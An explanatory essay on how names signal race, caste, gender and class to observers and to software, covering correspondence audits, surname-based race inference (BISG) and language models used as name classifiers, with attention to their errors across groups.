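# How names trigger perceptions of race, ethnicity and occupation, and what this means for computational use

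## What names tell people, and how researchers study it

People form impressions of strangers from their names. A reader who sees a first name or surname may assume that the person is a woman, a Muslim, a Black American or the child of poor parents, and may then make assumptions about what work that person would do well. Sociologists, economists and psychologists study these impressions because employers, landlords and officials often see an applicant's name before they meet the applicant. Computer scientists took up the subject because their programs process text full of names, and some programs now guess a person's race or sex from a name alone.

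### Four questions about one name

Researchers can ask how a particular person named Jasmine identifies, how often each racial or ethnic group uses the name, what observers assume when they read it, and how those observers then treat the person. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and many problems in this field come from answering one with evidence about another.

A person's identity is theirs to report. *Self-identified race* means the race or ethnicity that people give for themselves, for example on a census form or when they register to vote in a state that asks.

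*Naming frequency* is the share of people with a given name who belong to a group, and researchers calculate it from sources such as birth records or a census. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York state birth records for 1994 to 2012, in which 33 percent of girls named Jasmine had a Black mother. Those records list the mother's race, which may differ from the race the daughter later reports.

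*Perceived race* is the race or ethnicity that an observer associates with a name. Birth records do not contain it, so researchers have to ask observers. Gaddis showed people names and had them type the race or ethnicity they associated with each, or "none" if no clear one came to mind.

People may hold an association without acting on it, so researchers also study behavior, usually with a *correspondence audit*. In this type of field experiment, they send matched written applications or messages that differ only in a cue such as the name, and compare the replies. In the classic example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, under names they expected employers to read as white or as Black.

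The four answers can differ widely in a single case, and knowing one would not let anyone work out the others. Suppose a woman named Jasmine, whose parents came from Korea, applies for a job in New York. She describes herself as Asian. In the birth records, about one Jasmine in three had a Black mother. The recruiter assumes she is Black because he went to school with two Black girls named Jasmine. He phones her anyway, because her experience fits and he has an urgent vacancy. A second recruiter might have no racial association with the name and reject her application over a typing error.

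The same gap can mislead researchers. Gaddis notes that an earlier audit used Jasmine to signal a Black applicant, although Black mothers accounted for only a third of the Jasmines in the New York records. Such audits depend on what he calls *congruent perception*, meaning that the observer perceives the race the researcher meant the name to signal. If an employer thinks the "Black" applicant is white, the experiment has compared two applicants the employer believes are white, so equal replies are not evidence that the employer treats Black and white applicants equally.

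### What a name marks depends on the place and the period

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review for researchers who build language software, starts from a long-standing observation in anthropology: names both distinguish individuals and sort them into categories, and these two functions sometimes conflict. The Chuukese of Micronesia traditionally give every child a new name, which serves the first function. Most societies reuse names, which groups together the people who share one. The categories that names mark vary widely between societies. Icelanders still form last names from the father's first name, a practice also common in Sweden until the nineteenth century. The most widely marked category is sex. *Luca und Noah* (Nübling, 2018), a linguist's study of German first names, cites a comparison of 52 languages in which 85 percent marked sex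 in the name.

South Indian names are a standard example of names that mark caste, and they show how quickly a convention can change. *What's in a name?* (Venkatachalapathy, 2019), a historian's account of Tamil naming, describes the older pattern among upper-caste men: a home town, the father's name, the man's own name, and last a caste title such as Iyer or Mudaliar. In 1929 Periyar, a leader of the region's anti-caste movement, proposed at a conference that people drop the titles, and he dropped his own. Tamils now normally leave them off. Many use their father's first name in place of a surname, as *Why Tamilians Drop Their Last Names* (Venkat, 2024) reports of several generations of one family. The older convention holds elsewhere in the south, where India Together, an Indian news site, describes caste surnames in many districts and initials in others. Gautam and colleagues' statement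 that South Indian naming often marks caste is therefore true of some districts and communities, but it was more widely true in 1920 than it is today.

Even where people keep a caste surname, a reader has to know where its bearer comes from to interpret it. In *Secularism's Names*, the anthropologist Copeman notes that the surname Nayak points to one community in one region of India and to a different one elsewhere, and that Chaudhary may belong to a Hindu or a Muslim. An article in The Conversation makes a similar point about Rajput, a surname that suggests more social power in the north, where that caste is dominant, than in the south. Some people deliberately use this ambiguity to their advantage. Copeman describes a Christian from a Dalit family (Dalits are the people whom the caste system ranked lowest and treated as untouchable) who took a Hindu surname with different caste connotations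 in different regions. Some acquaintances think he is a Brahmin, others place him in another caste, and those who know him know that he is a Christian.

Andrea is the best-known example of a first name whose gender differs between countries, since Italian parents traditionally gave it to boys and German parents give it to girls. When a couple from Pistoia named their daughter Andrea, lower courts ordered the registry to change her name to Giulia Andrea, reasoning that Italian tradition treats Andrea as exclusively male. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, overturned that order and pointed to the name's neutral use in most of Europe. *Il genere dei nomi nel nuovo ordinamento dello stato civile* (Viggiani, 2013), a legal article on the case, appeared within months of the ruling of 20 November 2012.

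Gautam and colleagues give Nicola as a second case of the same kind, a boys' name in Italy and a girls' name in Germany, but in Germany the pattern depends on spelling. In Nübling's figures for German children registered in 2015, Nicola ranked higher among girls (717th) than boys (1,289th), while Nikola ranked higher among boys (554th) than girls (657th).

People also judge unfamiliar names by their sound. Nübling tells of a German linguist, Susanne Oelkers, who referred to the British linguist Greville Corbett as "she" throughout an article. In German, a name that ends in an unstressed *-e* belongs to a woman about nine times in ten, so Greville sounded female to her. When a family of Indian descent chose Kiran, a gender-neutral name in India, for their daughter, a German registry office classed it as male because it ends like Julian and Christian. The parents went to Germany's constitutional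 court and won in 2008. Oelkers and the officials had no experience of how often men or women bear these names, and they applied a rule from German names.

The gender people associate with a name can also change over time. At the end of the nineteenth century, more than nine in ten American babies named Leslie were boys, according to Coulmont (2014) in *Androgynous names in the USA*. Around 1950, boys and girls received the name equally often. By the end of the century it was mostly a girls' name, as Blevins notes in *Algorithmic Gender Inference*. According to Nübling, names that change gender in the United States usually go from boys to girls after a short neutral phase, and rarely the other way. Blevins and Mullen (2015), in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, therefore built a method for guessing gender that takes the period into account, whereas older tools treated each name as permanently male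 or female.

Class associations can be just as local. Kevin suggests a lower-class background to many Germans. The news site The Local reported that one respondent in Astrid Kaiser's survey of German teachers wrote, "Kevin is not a name – it's a diagnosis!" The remark shows how harsh the stereotype can be, but it is weak evidence of how many teachers share it. The sociologist Jürgen Gerhards has called Anglo-American first names in general a lower-class phenomenon in Germany, but Discover's *The Strange German Disease Called "Kevinism"* remarked that nobody seemed to have checked this against numbers. Such a stereotype can spread even when nobody knows how often each class uses the names.

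### Perceptions as shares of a population

If readings vary this much between observers, "the perceived race of Jasmine" has no single value. The useful quantity is a *perception distribution*: the shares of a stated population of observers who give each answer about a name. For a name *n*, an answer *r* and a population of observers *G*, the share is

P(*r* | *n*, *G*) = (observers in *G* who answer *r* when they see *n*) ÷ (all observers in *G* who see *n* and answer).

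Naming frequency looks similar, since it too is a set of shares that add up to one, but it divides by a different crowd:

F(*r* | *n*) = (bearers of *n* who belong to group *r*) ÷ (all bearers of *n*).

The first formula counts people who read the name Jasmine, while the second counts people named Jasmine, so their results can differ. If a third of Jasmines are Black, every observer could still answer "Black", or none could. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely perceptions follow frequencies for each name.

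As an invented example, suppose 100 recruiters in Chicago read the name Jasmine and 60 answer "Black", 25 "white", 5 "Hispanic" and 10 "none". Recording the name as "perceived as Black" would discard the other 40 answers, and an audit that relied on that label would be wrong in about 40% of cases. A hundred teachers in Rome might mostly answer "none". The two groups are different values of *G*, and neither is mistaken. A distribution of answers is hard to use unless we know who the observers were.

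The shares describe observers as a group and don't show how sure each person is. When observers split evenly between "Black" and "white" for a name, both halves may be confident in their answers, or everyone may be unsure and guessing. The difference could matter for an employer's decision, and researchers need to ask a further question, for instance about confidence, to detect it.

Results can also depend on how the question is asked. Gaddis let people type any answer, sorted the answers into categories afterwards, and counted the first word when someone gave several. A fixed list without a "none" option would push people with no association to pick a category. He also showed some respondents a first name alone and others the same first name with a surname, because employers nearly always see both on an application.

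Perception distributions also clarify what critics of name-based software mean by "cultural consensus". *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, points out that names are strings of letters with no race or gender of their own, and that any demographic signal comes from cultural consensus. A strong consensus is a perception distribution in which nearly everyone gives the same answer. It holds among particular people at a particular time, so researchers should choose whom to ask based on how they will use the results. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) limits its claim to the gender that people perceive from a written name, and suggests recruiting annotators with a fitting background, such as job recruiters at English-speaking companies.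 For a study of hiring, recruiters are surely a better choice than whoever is available online.

### What a language model could represent

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People mention names alongside places, religions, jobs and relatives, so the model also learns which descriptions tend to appear near which names, although nobody set out to teach it that.

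Researchers already use these associations, mostly for *identity inference*, which means guessing a person's group from their name. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) presents models as a way to do this in countries that publish no census data on surnames. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), a model sorts names into categories that vary by country: race in the United States, religious sect in Lebanon, and caste or ethnic group elsewhere. The main check uses 10,000 voters from Florida and North Carolina, 2,500 from each of four racial categories, who reported their race when they registered.

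Comparing a model's output with self-identified race is the right check for identity inference, but it doesn't test how well the model predicts perception. A model that gave the correct self-identified race for every Jasmine in Florida could still be a poor guide to what a Florida recruiter assumes on reading the name. *Perception modelling* means using a program to predict what observers associate with a name, including their mistakes. If recruiters wrongly take most Korean-American Jasmines for Black, a perception model should predict that they will, while an identity model that labelled them Black would be wrong.

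The two tasks also require different outputs. The 2026 voter study sets the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero, so that each name gets the model's most probable label. This is sensible for classification, but a perception model has to give the share of people who would choose each label, because a single label for Andrea or Jasmine hides the disagreement that a survey would find.

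Gautam and colleagues accept the study of perceptions but reject any attempt to infer a real person's identity from a name. They add that such perceptions are "highly contextual and non-universal", which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get them from a language model. Sociologists and psychologists who measure perceptions can say whom they asked, in which country and in what year. A model has learned from text by Italians and Germans, and by people who knew Leslie as a man's name and people who know it as a woman's, in proportions that probably match no population anyone has surveyed. The claim that a model represents people's perceptions can be tested only once somebody names the population and compares the model's shares with that population's answers.

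## Records of who bears which names, and programs that infer race from them

Most programs that infer race from a name start from counts of how many people of each race have that name. In the United States, these counts come from birth certificates, the census, mortgage applications and voter registration. Each source covers different people, and a program has the same gaps as the source it uses.

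### Names in the birth records

In the New York birth records that Gaddis used, 84 percent of babies named Latoya had Black mothers, as did 80 percent of those named Jamal, 61 percent of those named Leroy and 56 percent of those named Keisha. Researchers have used all four names to signal Black applicants in correspondence audits.

Only 18.9 percent of the Black children in the records had a name that was more common among the children of Black mothers than among those of white mothers. Black mothers gave 15 names more than 3,000 times each, including Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla, which white mothers also chose often. Isaiah was the only one of the 15 that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did.

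Four out of five Jamals had Black mothers, but fewer than one in five Black children had a distinctively Black name. A program that infers race from first names will therefore usually be right when it labels a Jamal as Black, but it will miss most Black people, because they have names like Joshua and Ashley.

Distinctively Black names became common fairly recently. Fryer and Levitt (2004), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, found in California's birth records that Black and white parents chose fairly similar names in the 1960s. Their choices diverged quickly in the early 1970s, especially in segregated neighborhoods, although some Black parents moved toward names that white parents favored. Fryer and Levitt thought the rise of the Black Power movement best explained this. Lieberson and Mikelson (1995), in *Distinctive African American Names*, found that people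 could usually tell a child's sex from a name that African American parents had invented, because the parents had kept to familiar sound patterns.

Fryer and Levitt also found that distinctively Black names had become a sign of class. On average, mothers who chose them lived in poorer areas and had less education. But the mothers' education varied widely between names. In Gaddis's New York records, 91.8 percent of DaQuans' mothers and 92.1 percent of Jabaris' mothers were Black, but 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, against 56.8 percent of the Jabaris'. After allowing for circumstances at birth, Fryer and Levitt found no worse outcomes in adulthood for people with distinctively Black names. That does not rule out discrimination by employers who see the name, since a reply to one application is a small part of a working life.

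### National files of surnames and first names

The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of every surname with at least 100 bearers. Its 2010 list held 162,253 surnames and covered about 90 percent of the population. By Gaddis's count, only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames are majority Black, and another 15 are between 40 and 50 percent Black. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, attribute the overlap between Black and white names to the long history of slavery.

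The Census Bureau has no matching list for first names. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, built one from mortgage applications. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and ethnicity, so the data contain self-identified race. Tzioumis generally kept names with at least 30 applicants. To include some rare ethnic names, he also kept names such as Takashi, which had 15 to 29 applicants who all belonged to one group.

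The file works well for white applicants and much less well for Black ones. When Tzioumis checked it on 20,000 applications from 2012, most of the Black applicants had first names whose bearers were less than 20 percent Black, as one would expect from the New York births. The file is also skewed, because mortgage applicants are richer and whiter than the country as a whole. Of the applicants, 82.3 percent were white and 4.2 percent were Black. Kozlowski and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, therefore rescaled each group's counts to match the census before using the file.

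*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses voter registration records from six Southern states that ask voters for their race: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. More than 90 percent of voters answer. The resulting files are much larger than Tzioumis's list and were the first to cover middle names.

| Record | People covered | Names covered | Main gap |
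|---|---|---|---|
| New York births, 1994–2012 | Children in one state | First names | Gives the mother's race; omits people who moved to the state |
| Census surname list, 2010 | About 90 percent of the population | 162,253 surnames | No first names or rare surnames |
| Tzioumis | 2.66 million mortgage applicants, 2007 and 2010 | 4,250 first names | Too few Black and Hispanic people |
| Rosenman and colleagues | About 38 million registered voters in six states | 136,000 first names, 125,000 middle names, 338,000 surnames | Too few Hispanic and Asian people; citizens only |

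Some of the voter figures are based on very few people. Rosenman and colleagues pooled seven files per state from 2018 to 2021, so a voter who stayed registered throughout counts seven times. They dropped names with fewer than 25 appearances, but four such voters are enough to pass that threshold, so one family could account for the whole entry for a rare surname. About 40 percent of the surnames have between 25 and 49 appearances. The file is a good guide for common surnames, and its racial shares correlate with the census shares at 0.95 or more for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

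The census and the voter rolls agree poorly on the category "Other", with a correlation of 0.16. Locklear and Oxendine, for example, are surnames of the Lumbee, a Native American people of North Carolina. Many people with these names fall under "Other" in the census, while nearly all of them appear as white or Black on the voter rolls.

### How place changes the inference

A surname's national racial make-up can mislead in a particular county. In the 2000 census, 89.9 percent of Americans named Washington were Black and 5.2 percent were white. In a county that is 1 percent Black and 95 percent white, a man named Washington could still be Black, but the chance that he is white may be much higher than 5.2 percent because most residents are white.

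Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, combines the two facts. For a name *n*, a race *r* and a place *g*,

P(*r* | *n*, *g*) = P(*n* | *r*, *g*) × P(*r* | *g*) ÷ P(*n* | *g*).

The last term is the same for every race, so it can drop out when we compare races. The census does not publish P(*n* | *r*, *g*), the share of each race in each place with a given surname. The usual solution is to assume that people of one race have the same mix of surnames everywhere, which gives

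P(*r* | *n*, *g*) ∝ P(*n* | *r*) × P(*r* | *g*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The surname list provides P(*r* | *n*), the share of Washingtons who are Black, and we need the reverse. Bayes' rule for the whole country shows that P(*n* | *r*) is proportional to P(*r* | *n*) ÷ P(*r*), where P(*r*) is the group's share of the population. Each race's weight is therefore

P(*r* | *n*) × P(*r* | *g*) ÷ P(*r*).

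In 2000, 12.1 percent of Americans were Black and 69.1 percent were white, counting Hispanic people separately as the surname list does. For Washington the weights are

- Black: 0.899 × 0.01 ÷ 0.121 = 0.074
- white: 0.052 × 0.95 ÷ 0.691 = 0.071

Between the two groups, Mr Washington has a 51 percent chance of being Black, down from about 95 percent if we knew only his surname. For Jackson, which was 53.0 percent Black and 41.9 percent white nationally, the weights are

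- Black: 0.530 × 0.01 ÷ 0.121 = 0.044
- white: 0.419 × 0.95 ÷ 0.691 = 0.576

A Jackson in this county has only a 7 percent chance of being Black. Residents of other races would lower all of these figures slightly. The national shares should come from the same census as the surname figures. With the shares for 2020, when 57.8 percent of Americans were white, Washington's figure would fall from 51 to 46.5 percent, because the calculation would mix two populations.

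Both names shift so much because the ratio of Black to white residents in this county is about one-seventeenth of the national ratio, which reduces the odds that any surname belongs to a Black person by the same factor. Nationally there are 17 Black Washingtons for each white one, so in this county the numbers are about even. For 90 percent of a surname's bearers in the county to be Black, more than 99 percent would have to be Black nationally, and no common surname reaches that level.

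Crabtree and Chykina (2018) showed in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* that the probability that a surname denotes a given race varies considerably with the local population, and more for some names than for others. A field experiment on employers may find less discrimination in mostly white counties because employers there are fairer, or because the surname used signals race less clearly there. Crabtree and Chykina advise researchers to choose names that signal the same group everywhere, and they wrote software to help find them.

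Employers' assumptions may not match these probabilities. Few recruiters know their county's exact racial make-up. A recruiter in a nearly all-white county may never have met anyone named Washington, and may rely on a national stereotype instead.

### Surname geocoding and its errors

The calculation for Mr Washington is the core of *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG, the standard American method of inferring race from records that omit it. Regulators have used it to check whether lenders treat borrowers of different races fairly, and political scientists have used it to compare voter turnout. BISG gives a probability for each race, and newer versions also multiply by a term for the first and middle names.

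The method fails where surnames within a racial group differ from the national pattern. Rosenman and colleagues found that Nguyen and Patel are more common among Asian voters in the South than national figures would predict, because Vietnamese and Indian Americans make up a larger share of Asian Americans there than in the rest of the country. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give Lee as an example of a surname for which ignoring place would be a mistake. A language model listed it among typical Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

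The place term can also introduce bias. When a Black family lives in a rich, mostly white neighborhood, BISG shifts its estimate of their race toward "white". *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* reports that in North Carolina the method misclassified about 40 percent of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65 percent in the richest. A researcher who used these labels to study Black voters would undercount the affluent ones.

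Users of BISG often assign each person to the most likely race and discard the probabilities, which adds further error. When Chasalow and colleagues did this for Florida's voters, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

Hard labels also make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose turnout in a town differs by 20 points between white and Black voters, but 10 percent of the people labelled white are Black and 30 percent of the people labelled Black are white. Under the assumptions that Chasalow and colleagues make, the measured gap shrinks by the sum of the two error rates, 40 percent, to 12 points. The same arithmetic applies to any audit or survey that sorts real people by the most likely race for their names.

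The method's accuracy depends on what information it uses. Rosenman and colleagues predicted the race of voters in each Southern state with name data from the other five. The error rate was 16.7 percent with census surnames alone and 13.2 percent with their files of first, middle and last names. The share of Asian voters the method missed fell from 50 to 41 percent. The overall error rates look low partly because most of the voters are white. A program that labelled every voter "white" would be wrong about 37 percent of the time.

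### Errors across groups

Lockhart and colleagues tested popular inference tools against people's own accounts of themselves. They wrote to people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 of them, 14 percent, completed a survey about their race, gender and background. The researchers then ran each person's published name through four tools that infer race or ethnicity and four that infer gender.

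The race tools were right for 47 to 86 percent of the scholars, depending on the tool. This scoring was generous, since a tool counted as correct if any of its labels matched, even if others were wrong. The most popular gender tool was wrong for 4.6 percent. Gautam and colleagues summarize these results as error rates of 4.6 to 86 percent, but 86 percent is the best race tool's accuracy. The race tools' error rates ranged from 14 to 53 percent.

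The 14 percent figure combines very uneven results. The best tool mislabelled fewer than 10 percent of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but between 55 and 80 percent of those who described themselves as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African. The errors for Black scholars come largely from the overlap in names shown in the birth and census records. Filipino scholars often have Spanish surnames, which probably explains many of the tool's errors for that group. The survey used American categories for scholars who live in many countries, and those who volunteered may differ from those who did not, so these rates describe this sample better than they describe the general public.

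Errors also varied within groups. The tool recognized Black scholars more often when a parent had a PhD than when their parents had not attended college. The reverse was true for Indian scholars. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that highly educated Black parents may choose distinctive names more often, or that Black people from less educated families may find it harder to succeed in academia with such names. A correction that treats all Black people's names as equally hard to classify will be wrong for some of them.

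Writing a Chinese name in the Latin alphabet can remove clues to the person's gender. The Mandarin names 张伟, usually a man's, and 张薇, usually a woman's, sound different, but English-language databases record both as "Zhang, Wei". The most popular gender tool misclassified 43 percent of Chinese women and 13 percent of Chinese men. Better reference data could not fix this, because the records don't contain the distinction.

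### Language models as classifiers

Language models can infer race without a table of surnames because their training text includes many people's names and backgrounds. Noah Dasanaike, a political scientist at Harvard, tested how well they do this in the January 2026 paper that measured BISG's errors in North Carolina, and again in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, published in October.

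The January paper's summary reports up to 84.7 percent accuracy for a language model and 68.2 percent for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7 percent on 300 Florida voters, and BISG scored 79.8 percent on the same voters. On the main balanced sample of 10,000 Florida voters, Gemini scored 83.8 percent and BISG 68.2 percent, but BISG had only the surname and county, while Gemini also had the first and middle names. In the October paper, Dasanaike gave BISG those names too, and it scored 78.0 percent, so Gemini's lead in a fair comparison is about 6 points.

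The table shows the share of each group that each method classified correctly in Florida. The last column weights the four rates by each group's share of Florida's registered voters, since a sample with equal numbers from each group is quite unlike the electorate.

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Equal groups | Florida's actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname and county | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% | 68.2% | about 81% |
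| BISG, all names and county | 91.5% | 67.0% | 93.1% | 60.4% | 78.0% | about 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all names and county | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% | 83.8% | about 88% |

In the real electorate, Gemini and the fuller version of BISG would be right equally often. Gemini does better with Black and Asian voters and worse with white ones, so a researcher's choice should depend on which errors matter most.

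Most of Gemini's advantage comes from first and middle names. With the surname alone it was right for 69.7 percent of the Florida voters, and with the full name for 82.8 percent. Adding the county gained only one point. Because Gemini relies less on place, its errors depend less on neighborhood income. The January paper found no clear link between income and Gemini's errors for Black voters in North Carolina. The October paper found that across North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, language models nearly halved the link between income and errors that BISG produces, but did not weaken it for Hispanic voters.

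The models' training text may have included voter files posted online, in which case a model could recall a voter's race instead of inferring it. Dasanaike found that the models still outperformed BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files are not posted publicly, and that they remained accurate for invented names and for people who registered after the models' training ended.

Performance varies widely between models. Dasanaike ran 35 of them on voters from four states at their lowest reasoning setting, which limits how much text a model writes before it answers. Thirty beat surname-only BISG in all four states, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the fuller version in all four. More reasoning sometimes made accuracy much worse. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73 percent of voters correctly with reasoning off and 33 percent with high reasoning. At the high setting it labelled 91 percent of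 voters white, although the sample contained equal numbers from each group. It may have relied on the fact that most Americans are white. Anyone who uses a model this way needs to test it, at the setting they plan to use, on people whose race they know.

### Sect, caste and nationality

In Dasanaike's tests outside the United States, accuracy depended heavily on local naming customs. Lebanon records each voter's religious sect, and Gemini identified the correct sect out of seven for 66.5 percent of a balanced sample. It was right for 97.2 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but for 34.2 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. In India, where only some names indicate caste, Gemini chose the correct one of four official caste categories for 75.3 percent of landowners in Bihar and 57.7 percent of village council heads in Rajasthan.

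Gemini identified whether Indian politicians were elected from seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or for Scheduled Tribes with 99.2 percent accuracy. This is weaker evidence about names than the results for ordinary Lebanese voters, because the test covered only two groups and 131 politicians, and the model may have been trained on text about many of them.

Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, compared how well language models and six conventional programs trained on labelled names could infer nationality. All of them had to choose among 99 nationalities, then 14 regions, then six continents. The language models did better at every level, and their wrong guesses at nationality were more often in the right part of the world. The language models' lead shrank as the categories grew broader, since spelling patterns alone are often enough to tell a European name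 from an Asian one.

NamSor, a commercial tool, depends on naming customs in the same way. Sebo (2023), in *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, found that it identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly, did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones, and mostly failed to recognize Latin American names. Many Latin American names are originally Spanish or Portuguese, so someone from Bogotá may have a name that suggests a European origin. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, a 2026 dataset on British researchers, warns that origins inferred from names cannot stand in for ethnicity or legal nationality.

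### What accuracy about identity leaves open

Lockhart and colleagues argue that researchers should sometimes refuse to make such inferences. They recommend name-based tools for studies of how other people perceive a person, reasoning that an outside observer would go by the name. That reasoning is sound, but their survey asked scholars about themselves and did not ask anyone to read the scholars' names, so it doesn't show that the tools' labels match what readers assume.

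A program may get someone's race wrong and still match what readers assume, as in the earlier example of Korean-American women named Jasmine. It can also become more accurate about race but worse at predicting readers' impressions if it uses information they lack or overlook. Gemini recognized 81.7 percent of Black voters in Florida, possibly by using faint clues in middle names that a busy recruiter would miss. BISG can use the racial make-up of a single city block, which most people who read an application do not know.

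Lockhart and colleagues note that earlier evaluations often compared a tool's labels with human guesses, which they criticize because a guess cannot establish who someone is. Those guesses are the right standard for modelling how people perceive names.

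## Field experiments that vary the name on an application

A correspondence audit records whether an employer phones an applicant named Lakisha Washington, but not what the employer thought on reading her name.

Labor statistics are a poor substitute for these experiments because employers see more of an applicant than researchers do. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that a Black and a white worker who look alike in a survey may have looked quite different to the person hiring. American researchers had earlier tried to address this by sending matched pairs of actors to apply for the same jobs in person. But the actors never matched perfectly, and they knew what the study was about, so some may have helped produce the result they expected. A résumé has no accent or manner, and researchers can send the same one under different names.

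### How an audit works

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment shows the usual steps. They began with résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online, and removed the names and contact details. They swapped the schools and employers so that they could send Boston résumés to Chicago firms and Chicago résumés to Boston firms. They limited the experiment to jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Then they sorted the résumés into a better and a worse group, and widened the difference by adding details such as volunteering, computer skills or a foreign language to the better ones.

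The researchers used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to find the first names with the highest ratios of white to Black use and of Black to white use. They added surnames associated with the same race, such as Baker, Murphy and Walsh for the white applicants and Jackson, Washington and Williams for the Black ones.

The team answered job advertisements in the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* from July 2001 to January 2002 and of *The Chicago Tribune* from July 2001 to May 2002. For each advertisement they usually chose four suitable résumés, two better and two worse, and randomly gave a Black name to one résumé in each pair and a white name to the other. They also assigned street addresses at random. The same résumé went out sometimes under a white name and sometimes under a Black one, so the two groups had the same experience and schooling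 on average. Any difference in replies too large to be chance therefore had to come from the names.

Employers replied almost entirely by phone. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own number and voice mailbox, and the team used the name and company in each message to match it to a résumé. They counted a callback when an employer left a message or sent an e-mail asking for an interview. Someone of the matching race and sex recorded each mailbox greeting, so callers heard a second cue to race and sex before they spoke. An employer who hung up during the greeting would have been counted as not calling back.

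### Callbacks in Boston and Chicago

The researchers sent 4,870 résumés, half with white names and half with Black names, in response to 1,323 job advertisements. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black names. Callback rates were higher in Boston (11.63 and 7.76 percent) than in Chicago (8.06 and 5.40 percent), but the proportional gap was almost identical. A white name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight more years of experience.

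These are averages over many employers, so they don't show which ones discriminated. For 83 percent of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Among the 220 that produced at least one, employers favored the white applicants in 111, favored the Black applicants in 46 and treated the two groups equally in 63. An employer who called one white applicant and no Black applicants may have discriminated, or may have liked that résumé best.

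A better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. Under white names, the better résumés got callbacks 10.8 percent of the time and the worse ones 8.5 percent. Under Black names the figures were 6.7 and 6.2 percent, a difference well within chance. The researchers had sorted the résumés by their own judgment, so they also ranked them by a statistical prediction of callbacks. By this measure, the callback rate rose with quality from 7.2 to 13.6 percent for white names and from 5.4 to 8.6 percent for Black names. Better credentials therefore helped Black applicants less under both measures, but only the first suggests that they made almost no difference.

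### Differences between individual names

Callback rates also varied widely from name to name. Among the Black women's names, the rate was 2.2 percent for Aisha and 3.8 percent for Keisha, but 9.1 percent for Latonya and 9.6 percent for Ebony, both higher than Emily's 7.9 percent. An audit that used only Ebony and Latonya as its Black women's names would have found almost no gap, since the white women's names averaged 9.9 percent.

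Some of the variation in callback rates between individual names is due to chance. Each woman's name went out on about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70, so Brad's rate of 15.9 percent represents about ten calls and Todd's 5.9 percent about four. When Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether the names within each group differed by more than chance, only the Black women's names did.

Employers may not have recognized every name equally well. The researchers had tried to check this beforehand by stopping people in public places in Chicago and asking them to describe a person with a given name, including whether the person was white, African-American or other, with the option to say they could not tell. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many people did not perceive them that way, so the researchers dropped both. This shows that people may not associate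 a name with a racial group even when it is much more common in that group, a finding that Gaddis calls often overlooked.

The check used only 30 people for each name, so a measured rate of 65 percent is accurate only to within about 17 points either way. The final list also included some names that had done fairly badly. About a third of respondents did not read Neil or Brendan as white, whereas nearly all of them read the list's Black names as Black. Employers who were unsure about Neil were presumably more likely to take him for a white man of no particular background than for a Black man, so this probably had little effect on the results. In an audit of, say, Jewish or Irish applicants, the same uncertainty could matter a great deal.

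A harder objection is that the names signaled something besides race. *Excludability* is the assumption that a name changes replies only through the attribute it is meant to signal. If Latoya and Tyrone suggested poor parents as well as Black ones, employers might have been avoiding applicants from poor families. There is some evidence for this in Massachusetts, where 61 percent of the mothers of girls with the experiment's Black names had finished high school, against 70 percent for Black girls in general. The white names came from better-educated families than the white average.

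Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class drove the results by comparing names within each race. If it did, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. In all four groups, divided by race and sex, these names tended to receive fewer, though the relationship was never statistically significant. Among the Black women's names, Aisha had the bearers with the best-educated mothers and received the fewest callbacks. The study also assigned addresses at random. If employers had been inferring poverty from Black applicants' names, an address in a richer neighborhood should have reassured them and helped Black applicants more than white ones. It raised both groups' chances, but did not help Black applicants more. Bertrand and Mullainathan also tested whether employers were put off by unusual names of any kind, and found that more common names did not systematically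 do better.

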